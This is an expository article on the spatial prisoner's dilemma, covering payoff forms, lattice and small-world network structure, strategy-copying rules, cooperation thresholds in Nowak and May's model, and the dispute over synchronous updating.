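# Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma on Lattices and Small-World Networks

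## The game, the networks and the copying rules

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a family of mathematical models in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population as players imitate successful ones. Players sit on the nodes of a network and play the prisoner's dilemma only with their immediate neighbours. From time to time, each player copies a neighbour's strategy, usually that of one who has earned more. Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known version, on a square grid, in 1992. Biologists, economists and physicists have since used these models to study how cooperation can last among individuals who would each do better by defecting. Szabó and Fáth's review for physicists, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, mentions cases ranging from hermaphroditic fish that take turns releasing eggs and sperm to viruses that share an infected cell.

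Much of this work concerns regular lattices and small-world networks. On a regular lattice, every node has the same small number of nearby neighbours. A small-world network is, roughly, a lattice in which a few links lead far away. Whether cooperators fare better on one than on the other depends on how many neighbours a player has, how many of those neighbours are linked to each other, the exact payoffs, the copying rule, and whether all players update their strategies at the same time. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, traced several apparent contradictions in the literature to such differences.

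### The payoffs

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defection then gives a higher payoff against both a cooperator (T > R) and a defector (P > S), so a player who cares only about its own payoff defects. Two such players receive P each, although they would have received R each by cooperating. A common additional condition is 2R > T + S, which makes steady cooperation better for the pair than taking turns exploiting each other.

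The players in these models have no memory. Each player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them until it copies another player's strategy. The models therefore exclude tit-for-tat and other strategies that react to an opponent's last move.

Four free payoffs are more than most studies want to vary, and two shortened forms are common.

| Form of the game | R | T | S | P |
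|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified game | 1 | b | 0 | 0 |
| Donation form | b − c | b | −c | 0 |
| Donation form, rescaled so that R = 1 | 1 | b/(b − c) | −c/(b − c) | 0 |

The payoffs in the simplified game depend only on the temptation b, which usually runs from 1 to 2. Because P equals S, the game breaks the strict ordering of payoffs, and a player who meets a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. Masuda and Aihara (2024), in *Spatial prisoner's dilemma optimally played in small-world networks*, first published in 2003, use this form and judge the effect of the broken condition negligible. Roca and colleagues are more cautious. They fix R = 1 and P = 0 and vary T and S separately, which places the simplified game on the border with the snowdrift game, where S is greater than P and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Results for the simplified game therefore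 describe the mildest edge of the prisoner's dilemma and need not hold where S is less than P.

*Social dilemmas, network reciprocity, and small-world property* (Pereira, Ferreira and colleagues, 2024) also sets out the donation form, which is easier to interpret. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, and a defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The key parameter is the ratio b/c. Both forms use the letter b, but a high temptation b is bad for cooperators, whereas a high benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is good for them. From the last row of the table, a donation game with b/c = 5 has T = 1.25 and S = −0.25. The simplified game with temptation 1.25 has the same T but S = 0, so it is easier for cooperators.

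### Why cooperators vanish in a well-mixed population

The baseline for everything else is a population without structure, in which anyone may meet anyone. Let x be the share of cooperators. Every player, whatever its own strategy, meets a cooperator with probability x, so the average payoffs are

cooperator: xR + (1 − x)S

defector: xT + (1 − x)P

and the defector's lead is

x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S).

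Both brackets that contain payoffs are positive in a prisoner's dilemma, so the lead is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The standard model of how shares change, the replicator equation, is

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff).

The right-hand side is negative for 0 < x < 1, so x falls to zero from any starting point short of full cooperation. In the donation form, defectors' payoff lead is c, and cooperators decline along an S-shaped curve. In the simplified game the lead is (b − 1)x, which shrinks as cooperators grow rare because defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit. Cooperators still disappear, but more slowly. Szabó and Fáth derive the same equation from individual behaviour by letting each player copy a randomly chosen player with a higher payoff, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff.

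The derivation assumes that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to meet a cooperator, which is no longer the case on a network. If strategies spread by copying between neighbours, cooperators tend to be next to other cooperators. A cooperator deep inside a cluster earns R from every neighbour, while a defector surrounded by its own imitators earns only P. Researchers use the models to study whether this advantage outweighs what defectors gain along the edges of the cluster.

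### Lattices and their triangles

Three numbers describe the networks. The degree k is the number of neighbours a node has. The average path length L is the mean number of links on the shortest route between two nodes. The clustering coefficient C is the probability that two neighbours of a node are also neighbours of each other.

For a regular lattice, one can find C by counting how many pairs of a cell's neighbours are themselves adjacent. In the four-neighbour square lattice (the von Neumann neighbourhood), a cell's northern and eastern neighbours touch only at a corner. The lattice has no diagonal links, so it has no triangles and C = 0. The eight-neighbour square lattice (the Moore neighbourhood) includes the diagonals. The eight cells around a centre form 28 pairs, of which 12 are adjacent, so C = 12/28 = 3/7. On a tiling of hexagons, the six cells around a centre form a ring in which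 each touches the next, so 6 of the 15 pairs are adjacent and C = 2/5.

| Lattice | Degree k | Linked pairs among a node's neighbours | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-neighbour square | 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Hexagonal | 6 | 6 of 15 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Eight-neighbour square | 8 | 12 of 28 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |
| Ring | 4 | 3 of 6 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
| Ring | 6 | 9 of 15 | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Ring | 8 | 18 of 28 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |

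Here, "hexagonal" means the tiling just described, in which the players are the cells and each has six neighbours. Physicists often call this network triangular, because lines drawn between the centres of neighbouring cells form triangles. Other authors use "hexagonal" for the honeycomb network, in which the players sit at the corners of the hexagons. A honeycomb node has three neighbours and belongs to no triangle, so its degree and clustering differ, and findings for one network do not carry over to the other.

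The ring lattice places the nodes on a circle and links each to its k nearest, half on either side. Newman, in *Models of the Small World*, gives its clustering as

C = 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1)),

which climbs towards 3/4 as k grows. A ring with k = 8 is thus a good deal more clustered than the eight-neighbour square lattice, although every player has eight neighbours in both. Its paths are also far longer. On a ring L grows in proportion to the number of nodes N, and on a square lattice only with the square root of N. Masuda and Aihara point out that rewiring can therefore change both quantities over a wider range on a ring, which makes its effects easier to see there than on a grid.

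### From lattice to small world

A random network has short paths and hardly any triangles, and a ring has many triangles and long paths. Social networks tend to combine triangles with short paths. The Watts-Strogatz model of 1998 produces that combination by moving some of a ring's links:

1. Place N nodes on a circle and link each to its k nearest. This makes Nk/2 links.
2. Take the first node and its link to the next node clockwise. With probability p, detach the far end and attach it to a node drawn at random from the whole ring, barring duplicate links and links from a node to itself. Otherwise leave the link alone.
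3. Go on to the next node clockwise and do the same, until the lap is complete.
4. Make a second lap for the links to second-nearest neighbours, and so on for k/2 laps, so that each link has had one chance to move.

At p = 0 the ring is intact, and at p = 1 every link has moved. Even then some trace of the procedure remains, as Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, observe: each node keeps hold of the near end of k/2 links, so nobody ever has fewer than k/2 neighbours. (Readers who turn to their paper should know that they write 2k for the degree, where this account writes k.)

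Barrat and Weigt also explain how clustering declines. A triangle of the original ring survives only if all three of its links stay where they were. Each stays with probability 1 − p, so

C(p) ≈ C(0) × (1 − p)³.

Random links also close a few new triangles, but their contribution is of the order of 1/N. Path length falls much sooner, because a single shortcut shortens the route between its two ends and also the routes between nodes near one end and nodes near the other.

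A ring of 1,000 nodes of degree 10 has 5,000 links. When the ring is intact, C is 2/3 and L is about 50. With p = 1/64, about 78 links move on average. Newman, reporting the simulations of Watts and Strogatz, gives L as 7.4 for that value, a fall of 85 per cent, while the formula gives C as 0.64, a fall of less than 5 per cent. With p = 1/4, L is 3.6, close to the 3.2 of a fully random network, but C has also fallen, to about 0.28. In the random network C is 0.01. In the small-world range, between the intact ring and the random network, paths are already short and most triangles remain.

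Newman reports that, in a variant that adds shortcuts to the ring without removing any links, about five and a half shortcuts halve the average path length and 56 cut it to a tenth. These numbers do not depend on the size of the ring, provided it is large enough and p is small. Barrat and Weigt likewise find that the p needed to halve L is proportional to 1/N. The effect of a given p on path length therefore depends on the size of the network. On a ring of degree 10, p = 0.001 moves about five links among 1,000 nodes and about 5,000 links among a million.

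The Watts-Strogatz procedure makes it hard to isolate the effect of shortcuts on cooperation because it changes three things at once. Rewiring lowers clustering, shortens paths and makes the nodes' degrees unequal, since the random ends land on some nodes more often than on others. With k = 8, the standard deviation of the degrees is about 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 2 at p = 1. Unequal degrees affect payoffs because players usually add up their payoffs over all their neighbours. In the simplified game, a cooperator with eleven cooperating neighbours earns 11 and one with five earns 5, though both behave the same way, and neighbours who compare earnings will copy the first more readily. The variant with added shortcuts also raises the mean degree.

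Degree-preserving rewiring removes this disturbance. It picks two links, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and swaps their ends to make 1–4 and 3–2, so every node keeps the same number of neighbours. Masuda and Aihara use this method to keep degrees fixed, starting from a ring and from an eight-neighbour square lattice. Enough swaps produce a random regular graph, in which every node has degree k, the partners are random, and triangles are very rare if the network is large.

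Clustering and path length still change together under this procedure, though at small p almost all the change is in path length. Swapping the links of the four-neighbour square lattice, as Szabó and Fáth describe, avoids this overlap. That lattice has no triangles, so C starts at zero and stays close to it while L drops. The comparison is still imperfect, because the rewiring also breaks up the lattice's many loops of four links.

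The random regular graph is also useful as a second baseline. Unlike players in a well-mixed population, players on a lattice have few, fixed partners, and those partners are arranged in space. Roca and colleagues compare each lattice with a random regular graph of the same degree to isolate the effect of spatial arrangement, and they criticize earlier work for comparing lattices only with well-mixed populations.

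### The copying rules

The total payoff of player i, added up over its neighbours, is πᵢ. Some models also let each player play against itself. In the simplified game this gives every cooperator one extra point and every defector nothing, so self-play favours cooperation. On networks of degree 4 with S = 0 and the Fermi rule (defined below) with K = 1, Pereira and colleagues found full cooperation over a narrower range of temptation values when they left self-play out.

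**Best-neighbour imitation**, also called unconditional imitation, is deterministic. Player i adopts the strategy of whoever has the highest π among itself and all its neighbours. It keeps its own strategy unless a neighbour has earned strictly more.

**The replicator rule** has player i draw one neighbour j at random. If j has earned no more than i, nothing happens. If j has earned more, i copies j with probability

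(πⱼ − πᵢ)/Φ, where Φ = max(kᵢ, kⱼ) × [max(1, T) − min(0, S)].

Dividing by Φ, the largest payoff difference that could arise, keeps the probability between 0 and 1. In the simplified game on a lattice, Φ is k × b. In a well-mixed population, this rule reproduces the replicator equation, which gives the rule its name.

**The Fermi rule** also starts from one random neighbour j, and player i copies it with probability

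1/(1 + exp(−(πⱼ − πᵢ)/K)).

Under the Fermi rule, a player copies a neighbour with an equal payoff with probability one half. When K is close to zero, players nearly always copy a better-paid neighbour and almost never a worse-paid one. When K is very large, the probability of copying is close to one half whatever the payoffs. Unlike the two rules above, the Fermi rule lets a player switch to a strategy that has done worse. Roca and colleagues write β for 1/K and call it the intensity of selection. Only the size of K relative to the payoffs matters, so doubling every payoff has the same effect as halving K. Since payoffs are summed over neighbours, the same K tends to represent less noise on a lattice of degree 8 than on one of degree 4.

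**Death-birth updating** comes from biology. A random player i dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place with a copy of themselves. Each neighbour j has fitness

fⱼ = 1 − w + wπⱼ,

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the game counts. The place goes to a cooperator with probability

(sum of f over the cooperating neighbours)/(sum of f over all neighbours).

The dead player's payoff does not affect the choice of replacement. When w is close to zero, the game affects that choice only slightly, so it is nearly random. Mathematicians have derived exact conditions for this case, called weak selection, including the well-known rule that compares b/c with the number of neighbours.

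Other studies use related rules. Under the multiple replicator rule, a player checks all its neighbours at once, which makes a change of strategy more likely. The Moran rule, as Roca and colleagues use it, resembles death-birth but considers the player's own payoff alongside its neighbours' payoffs. To add noise, Masuda and Aihara weight each candidate's strategy by its payoff raised to a power m. With m = 1, the chance of being copied is proportional to payoff, and as m grows, the rule approaches best-neighbour imitation. Under all these rules, players copy strategies. A player who instead chose the best reply to its neighbours' current choices would always defect, on any network, because defection yields a higher payoff whatever those choices are.

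### Four rules in one neighbourhood

In the simplified game with b = 1.2 and no self-play, a lone defector on a four-neighbour square lattice of cooperators exploits four neighbours and earns 4.8. Each of those neighbours has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. All other cooperators earn 4.

When one of the cooperators beside the defector revises its strategy, its neighbours are one defector with a payoff of 4.8 and three cooperators with payoffs of 4 each. Under best-neighbour imitation, the cooperator is certain to become a defector because 4.8 is the highest payoff. Under death-birth updating with w = 1, the chance of each strategy taking the site is proportional to the total payoff of the neighbours using it. The cooperators' total is 12, so a defector takes the site with probability 4.8/16.8, or 0.29.

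The contrast is sharper when the defector is the one being updated. None of its neighbours has earned more than 3, so under best-neighbour imitation it never changes. Under death-birth updating, the defector dies and its earnings no longer count. All four candidates for the empty site are cooperators, so a cooperator always replaces it.

| Rule | Cooperator beside the defector turns defector | Defector turns cooperator |
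|---|---|---|
| Best-neighbour imitation | 1 | 0 |
| Replicator rule | 0.09 | 0 |
| Fermi rule, K = 1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Death-birth, w = 1 | 0.29 | 1 |

The figures are probabilities for a single opportunity to revise. A lone defector is therefore certain to spread under best-neighbour imitation and the replicator rule, quickly under the former and slowly under the latter. Under death-birth updating, where one player dies at a time, the first change on the lattice eliminates the defector in 7 cases out of 15. The network, payoffs and starting position are the same for every rule.

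### All at once or one at a time

The remaining choice is when players revise their strategies. With synchronous updating, all players play, compare payoffs and switch at the same time, as in a species whose generations do not overlap. With one-at-a-time updating, also called asynchronous or random sequential updating, a single random player revises, and the payoffs around it change before the next player revises. Szabó and Fáth think this better describes many social systems, in which people change their minds independently of each other. They also describe an intermediate scheme in which each player revises only with probability μ. Updating is synchronous at μ = 1 and becomes one-at-a-time as μ approaches zero. Death-birth updating, as defined above, is one-at-a-time.

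The lone defector shows that timing can matter even when the rule involves no chance. Suppose again that b = 1.2 and players imitate their best neighbour. If all players revise together, the four cooperators around the defector switch at once, forming a cross of five defectors. Each arm of the cross now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3.6. Every cooperator next to the cross has a cooperating neighbour who earns 4, so no more of them switch and the cross stays at five. If the players revise one at a time, the first of the four cooperators to have its turn switches, which lowers the original defector's payoff, so that both defectors earn 3.6. The other three cooperators each have a cooperating neighbour who earns 4, so they don't switch and the number of defectors stays at two.

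A strategy that has died out cannot return under a copying rule, since nobody is left to copy. A finite population with a chance-based copying rule can therefore end up all cooperators or all defectors and never change again. Szabó and Fáth note that the time this takes increases very rapidly with population size. In practice, researchers measure the cooperation level in a simulation as the share of cooperators on a long plateau, and a run that stops before the plateau gives a wrong figure. Roca and colleagues reject Christoph Hauert's results for chance-based rules, from an earlier survey of lattice games, because they estimate that the runs lasted less than a tenth of the time the system needed to settle.

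## Lattices with deterministic copying: Nowak and May's result and its tests

In their 1992 *Nature* paper, *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, Martin Nowak and Robert May showed that placing players on a grid could be enough for cooperators without memory to survive among defectors. They used the simplified game, best-neighbour imitation and synchronous updating, so only the starting pattern was random. With these payoffs, cooperators die out in a well-mixed population whenever the temptation b is above 1, but on the grid they coexisted with defectors over a wide range of b. Nowak and May's longer paper, *The Spatial Dilemmas of Evolution* (1993), described the symmetrical patterns that some starting positions produce and named them "dynamical fractals" and "evolutionary kaleidoscopes".

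Nowak and May worked mostly on the eight-neighbour square lattice, sometimes letting each player also play against itself. Self-play gives every cooperator one extra point, which raises the thresholds. The best-known regime, in which the pattern never settles, lies between b = 9/5 and b = 2 with self-play and between 8/5 and 5/3 without it. At b = 1.9, for example, the pattern keeps changing with self-play, but without it the lattice settles into a static population of defectors. The calculations below exclude self-play unless otherwise stated.

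### A handful of thresholds

A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns m, and a defector with n cooperating neighbours earns nb. Which of them earns more changes only when b passes the fraction m/n. With eight neighbours, just ten such fractions lie between 1 and 2:

7/4, 5/3, 8/5, 3/2, 7/5, 4/3, 5/4, 6/5, 7/6 and 8/7.

The exact value of b makes no difference between two successive fractions. For example, two runs from the same start at b = 1.61 and b = 1.66 go through the same patterns step for step. Self-play adds 9/8, 9/7 and 9/5 to the list. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) repeated the experiment on a grid of 999 × 999 cells. It counts 27 thresholds above b = 1 and attributes the sudden onset of chaos to them.

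The model is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state together under one fixed rule. A cell's next strategy depends on its neighbours' payoffs, which depend on their neighbours' strategies, so the rule has to take 25 cells into account. Kolotev, Malyutin and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic fractals in spatial evolutionary games*, point out that a full table of the rule would have 2²⁵ entries, about 34 million. The table for Conway's Game of Life, the most famous cellular automaton, has 512 entries.

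Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, a chapter of his textbook on evolutionary dynamics, shows what this rule produces on a grid of 100 × 100 cells whose opposite edges join:

| Temptation b | Pattern after a random start |
|---|---|
| 1.10 | Mostly cooperators, with thin, motionless lines of defectors |
| 1.15 | The same, but the ends of the lines flicker |
| 1.24 | The lines begin to join up |
| 1.35 | A network of defectors whose lines pulse between one and three cells wide |
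| 1.55 | An irregular, motionless network of defectors in a mostly cooperative world |
| 1.65 | Mostly defectors; clusters of cooperators grow, collide and break up without end |
| 1.70 | Mostly defectors, with a few motionless clusters of cooperators |

### One defector among cooperators

A single defector in a world of cooperators is enough to find most of the important thresholds. The defector has eight cooperating neighbours and earns 8b. Each of those neighbours touches seven cooperators and earns 7, and every other cooperator earns 8. Since 8b is greater than 8 whenever b is greater than 1, all eight neighbours copy the defector, and after one step there is a 3 × 3 block of defectors. The payoffs in and around the block are now as follows, with 8 everywhere further out:

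```
 7    6    5    6    7
 6    5b   3b   5b   6
 5    3b   0    3b   5
 6    5b   3b   5b   6
 7    6    5    6    7
```

The central defector now earns nothing because all its neighbours are defectors, and it stays a defector because it has no cooperator to copy. A defector at a corner of the block earns 5b, and its best-paid cooperating neighbour earns 7, so it turns back into a cooperator if 5b < 7, or b < 7/5. A defector in the middle of a side has cooperating neighbours that earn at most 6 and two corner defectors as neighbours that earn 5b, so it turns back if 5b < 6, or b < 6/5.

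The cooperators around the block all touch a corner defector, and they all touch a cooperator further out who earns 8. They switch to defection only if 5b > 8, or b > 8/5. These three comparisons settle the next step:

| Range of b | What happens to the 3 × 3 block |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6/5 | It shrinks to one defector and the cycle restarts: 1, 9, 1, 9 |
| 6/5 to 7/5 | Its corners turn back, leaving a cross of five, which then shrinks to one: 1, 9, 5, 1 |
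| 7/5 to 8/5 | Nothing changes |
| Above 8/5 | It grows to a 5 × 5 block |

In the cross of five, each arm earns 5b and touches a cooperator who earns 7, so when b is below 7/5 all four arms return to cooperation at once. The original defector's neighbors copy it because it earns more, but once they surround it, everyone in the block earns less and they change back. When b is between 7/5 and 8/5, the nine defectors remain but cannot spread.

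Above 8/5 the defectors spread from the corners. On the 5 × 5 block, a corner defector still earns 5b, which is more than 8, and converts the five cooperators it touches. The middle of each side does not touch a corner. There a defector earns 3b and touches cooperators who earn 5, so it turns back as long as b is less than 5/3. For b between 8/5 and 5/3, the step after the 5 × 5 block adds 20 defectors at the corners and removes 4 from the sides, leaving 41. Repeating this exchange at every new corner and edge produces the kaleidoscopes. (Nowak's chapter gives 9 and 6 as the payoffs to beat at the corners and along the sides. Those figures belong to the version with self-play, as does the 9/5 in its list of thresholds.)

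With self-play, the cooperators' payoffs of 8 and 5 rise to 9 and 6. Defector clusters then spread at their corners when 5b > 9 and retreat along their sides when 3b < 6, so both happen when 9/5 < b < 2.

### Straight fronts

Cooperators gain ground along straight boundaries. Suppose cooperators fill one half of a lattice and defectors the other, with a straight line between them. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a cooperator on the line has two cooperating neighbours beside it and three behind it, so it earns 5. A defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. If 5 > 3b, the defectors on the line switch to cooperation, and the boundary moves one row into the defectors' half.

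Counting neighbours in the same way for the other lattices gives the following limits. The last column repeats the lone-defector calculation for each lattice.

| Lattice | Cooperator on the front | Defector on the front | Cooperators advance if | A lone defector's block spreads if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-neighbour square | 3 | b | b < 3 | b > 4/3 |
| Hexagonal (six neighbours) | 4 | 2b | b < 2 | b > 2 |
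| Eight-neighbour square | 5 | 3b | b < 5/3 | b > 8/5 |

With more neighbours per cell, a defector on the front can exploit more cooperators, and the limit falls. Past the limit, the front stands still because each cooperator on it has a neighbour behind it that earns the maximum payoff. On the eight-neighbour lattice, that maximum is 8 and a defector on the front earns 3b, so defectors cannot push the front back until b exceeds 8/3.

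The same count works for payoffs outside the simplified game. If the sucker's payoff S is not zero, the condition b < 5/3 becomes T − S < 5/3, and for six neighbours it becomes T − S < 2. Roca and colleagues simulated best-neighbour imitation over the whole range of T and S and found that these two lines separate nearly full cooperation from nearly full defection on the respective lattices. Lowering S therefore hurts cooperators as much as raising T by the same amount. In the donation form, where b is now the benefit and c the cost, a front cooperator with eight neighbours earns 5b − 8c and the defector opposite earns 3b. The front advances if b/c is above 4, or above 3 with six neighbours and 2 with four. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein, in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002), also derive conditions for invasion and coexistence from local payoffs.

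Fronts can only help cooperators who already form a cluster. A lone cooperator earns nothing and vanishes in one step. Nowak gives the conditions under which small groups of cooperators survive or grow in a world of defectors. A 2 × 2 square grows into ever larger squares if b is less than 3/2 and dies out if b is greater. A 3 × 3 square also grows in all directions when b is below 3/2. Between 3/2 and 5/3 it grows along its sides but not at its corners, gaining 12 cells in the first step. Between 5/3 and 8/3 it neither grows nor shrinks. A 2 × 3 rectangle is enough to start an invasion up to b = 5/3. Between 3/2 and 5/3, a group of ten cooperators that Nowak calls a walker can move across a world of defectors without growing. Two walkers that collide can set off an expansion.

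### The window where neither side wins

When the temptation payoff b is between 8/5 and 5/3 on the eight-neighbour lattice, defectors spread at corners and cooperators spread along straight lines. The pattern keeps changing, but in a large lattice the fraction of cooperators stays almost constant at about 0.30 from most starting positions. A deterministic run on a finite grid must eventually repeat itself because the grid has finitely many states, but Nowak remarks that this can take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

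Kolotev and colleagues tested the version with self-play on square lattices with joined edges. For each value of b, they ran 25 random starts, discarded the first 1,000 steps and averaged over up to 20,000 more. The cooperation level fell from between 0.7 and 0.9 just below b = 9/5 to about 0.3 just above it. Above the threshold, it agreed with 12 ln 2 − 8, or 0.318, the value Nowak and May found in 1993 for the kaleidoscope that grows from one defector. Individual runs varied much more above 9/5 than below it, but the variation shrank as the lattice grew. That random starts and a perfectly symmetrical one gave similar levels is good evidence that the level depends on the rule rather than the starting pattern, at least when all players update at the same time.

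Researchers disagree more about the shape of the patterns, though this dispute has no bearing on how many cooperators survive. Kolotev and colleagues found that the length of the boundary between cooperators and defectors grows in proportion to the area of the lattice, so the boundary runs throughout a large grid. They call it a random fractal of dimension 2. According to *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games*, the patterns are not fractals.

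The other two lattices show how much the window depends on geometry. On the hexagonal lattice, a lone defector's block starts to spread at b = 2, exactly where the straight front stops, so the two ranges do not overlap. Nowak reports that cooperators and defectors coexist there too, but in nearly static patterns with no dynamic equilibrium. On the four-neighbour lattice, the ranges overlap from b = 4/3 to 3, but Nowak finds the kaleidoscopes only between 4/3 and 3/2. Between 3/2 and 2, clusters of cooperators expand horizontally and vertically and form a rectangular network that he compares to railway lines.

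### What a front calculation leaves out

Cooperators on the eight-neighbour lattice advance along straight fronts at every b below 5/3, but Nowak's patterns show that they do not always take over completely. When two fronts close in on a region of defectors, they reduce it to a line one cell wide. Each defector in that line touches six cooperators, three on either side, and earns 6b, while the cooperators beside it earn 5, so the line cannot be removed. Below b = 4/3, it cannot spread either, because the cooperators next to it have neighbours behind them who earn 8. Just above 4/3, 6b exceeds 8 and the line widens to three cells. Its outer cells then earn only 3b, less than the cooperators' 5, and become cooperators again. This is the pulsing network at b = 1.35. Szabó and Fáth describe how such lines link up into a network that stops the cooperators' advance.

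Whether a front moves also depends on its direction. On the four-neighbour lattice, a straight horizontal front advances at every b up to 3. On a diagonal, stepped front, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while each defector earns 2b. If b is greater than 1, no defector switches, because it earns more than the cooperators next to it. No cooperator switches if 2b is less than the 4 earned by the cooperators behind the front. The diagonal front therefore stands still for every b between 1 and 2.

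A random start also has to contain clusters that can grow. If half the cells are cooperators, about one position in 512 holds a fully cooperating 3 × 3 block, and such blocks quickly become rarer at lower starting shares. Szabó and Fáth varied the initial share of cooperators on a lattice of a million cells, repeating each run ten times. The final cooperation level depended on the initial share at b = 1.35, where patterns freeze, but not at b = 1.65, inside the shifting window. At both values, repeated runs differed much more when few cooperators were present at the start.

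Roca and colleagues, by contrast, found that the boundary between cooperation and defection stayed in the same place whether they started with one third, one half or two thirds cooperators. They attribute this to all these starts containing at least one cluster that could grow. The two results are compatible. If the start contains a suitable cluster, the straight-front limit predicts well the b at which cooperation collapses on the eight-neighbour lattice. Below that b, the level of cooperation depends on the leftover defectors, and therefore on the start.

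### The dispute over synchronous updating

In 1993, Huberman and Glance's *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* challenged the assumption that all players update their strategies at the same instant. They argued that natural populations seldom have a common clock, so a model that updates everyone together may generate patterns that do not occur in nature. This problem was already known from simulations of magnets.

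They repeated one of Nowak and May's experiments, with a single defector in the middle of a 99 × 99 lattice of cooperators and with self-play. Under synchronous updating, they obtained the same kaleidoscopic pattern as Nowak and May, shown after 217 generations. They then let at most one player at a time copy its highest-scoring neighbour, keeping the average number of updates per generation the same. Within about a hundred generations, every player was a defector. They reported the same outcome from any starting configuration with at least one defector.

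Counting payoffs explains much of the difference. Under synchronous updating, a long straight front of cooperators advances as a whole. If players update one at a time, a single defector on the front switches first. Without self-play, this new cooperator earns 3, and the best-paid cooperators behind it now earn 6. But the defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbors instead of three, so each earns 4b. If b is above 3/2, 4b exceeds 6, and the new cooperator returns to defection at its next chance to revise. With self-play, the limit is 7/4. Huberman and Glance's kaleidoscope requires b between 9/5 and 2, which is above that limit, so the cooperators could no longer advance steadily along a long front, while the defectors could still spread from the corners.

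However, cooperators can sometimes spread without a long front. Nowak shows a single 3 × 3 block of them invading a world of defectors at b = 1.59, with one-at-a-time updating and no self-play. A defector at the end of a short side touches fewer cooperators than one in the middle of a long front, so new cooperators can establish themselves there and fill in the row. Cooperators therefore expand under this updating scheme at b = 1.59, but die out under it in Huberman and Glance's experiment.

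Huberman and Glance also simulated an intermediate case in which players updated one at a time but acted on old scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperators survived. This weakens their case a little, since information in real populations is often out of date. However, they stress that delayed updating does not reduce to the synchronous model.

Nowak and May, with Sebastian Bonhoeffer, replied the following year in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation* (1994). They dropped several of the original simplifications: they scattered the cells at random in two or three dimensions, let chance partly decide the winner of each site, and let interactions take place in continuous time. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted. They defended coexistence over a range of payoffs, not the kaleidoscopes. Nowak later wrote that random updating makes kaleidoscopes and dynamic fractals impossible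 because it breaks the symmetry they need, and that irregular boundaries favour defectors.

Later work has mostly supported both Nowak and May's general claim and Huberman and Glance's objection. Hauert, whose survey of lattice games Roca and colleagues dispute, writes on his website, EvoLudo, that the benefit of spatial structure in the prisoner's dilemma is robust to the updating order and to the choice of a square, triangular or hexagonal lattice. Roca and colleagues' own sweep found that updating order seldom matters and that Huberman and Glance's game falls in a small region where it does. Huberman and Glance's counterexample is thus correct but unrepresentative. It does show that the value 0.318 requires players to update simultaneously, so it is not the universal constant of cooperation on lattices that Nowak and May's results had seemed to suggest. Noisy copying rules, which later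 studies usually combine with one-at-a-time updating, further lower the temptation to defect that cooperators can withstand.

### Which clusters survive the collapse

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games*, examined which groups of cooperators account for the cooperation level at each b. He compared an eight-neighbour lattice of 100 × 100 cells with a random regular graph of the same size and degree but almost no triangles. Players used best-neighbour imitation with synchronous updating and no self-play, and on average half of them started as cooperators. For each network and each b, Segovia-Martin ran 1,000 random starts for 100 steps and used a program to classify the surviving clusters by shape. All the random-graph runs used the same graph.

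| Temptation b | Cooperation level, lattice | Cooperation level, random regular graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.914 |
| 1.10 | 0.937 | 0.917 |
| 1.20 | 0.897 | 0.499 |
| 1.30 | 0.903 | 0.434 |
| 1.40 | 0.824 | 0.211 |
| 1.50 | 0.901 | 0.071 |
| 1.55 | 0.883 | 0.003 |
| 1.60 | 0.430 | 0.002 |
| 1.65 | 0.209 | 0.003 |
| 1.70 | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1.80 | 0.00005 | 0.004 |
| 2.00 | 0.000008 | 0.0003 |

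Cooperation levels on the lattice and the random graph hardly differ up to b = 1.10. From there to about b = 1.55, more than four fifths of players on the lattice cooperate, while cooperation on the random graph declines to almost nothing. Degree, payoffs and copying rule are the same on both networks, so the arrangement of the links must cause this gap. Above b = 5/3, cooperation is rare on both networks but more common on the random graph. At b = 1.70, about 40 in 10,000 players cooperate there, compared with about two in 10,000 on the lattice.

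The stable clusters of cooperators also differ in shape. On the lattice, every stable cluster above b = 5/3 was a filled rectangle with sides of at least three cells. At b = 1.70, 77 per cent of them were 3 × 3 squares and 19 per cent were 3 × 4 rectangles. On the random graph, most were stars. The smallest star is a central cooperator, or hub, with eight cooperating neighbours. A larger one has two linked hubs and 14 other members. At b = 1.80, these two kinds made up about 90 per cent of the stable clusters.

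In both shapes, at least one cooperator has only cooperating neighbours and earns 8. In a 3 × 3 square, the side cells earn 5, the corner cells earn 3, and the best-paid defectors outside earn 3b. All eight border cells touch the centre, so they keep cooperating as long as 3b is less than 8. In a star, each outer member may earn only 1, but it touches the hub and copies only the hub. A defector outside an isolated star touches one cooperator and earns b, so the star's members keep cooperating as long as b is less than 8.

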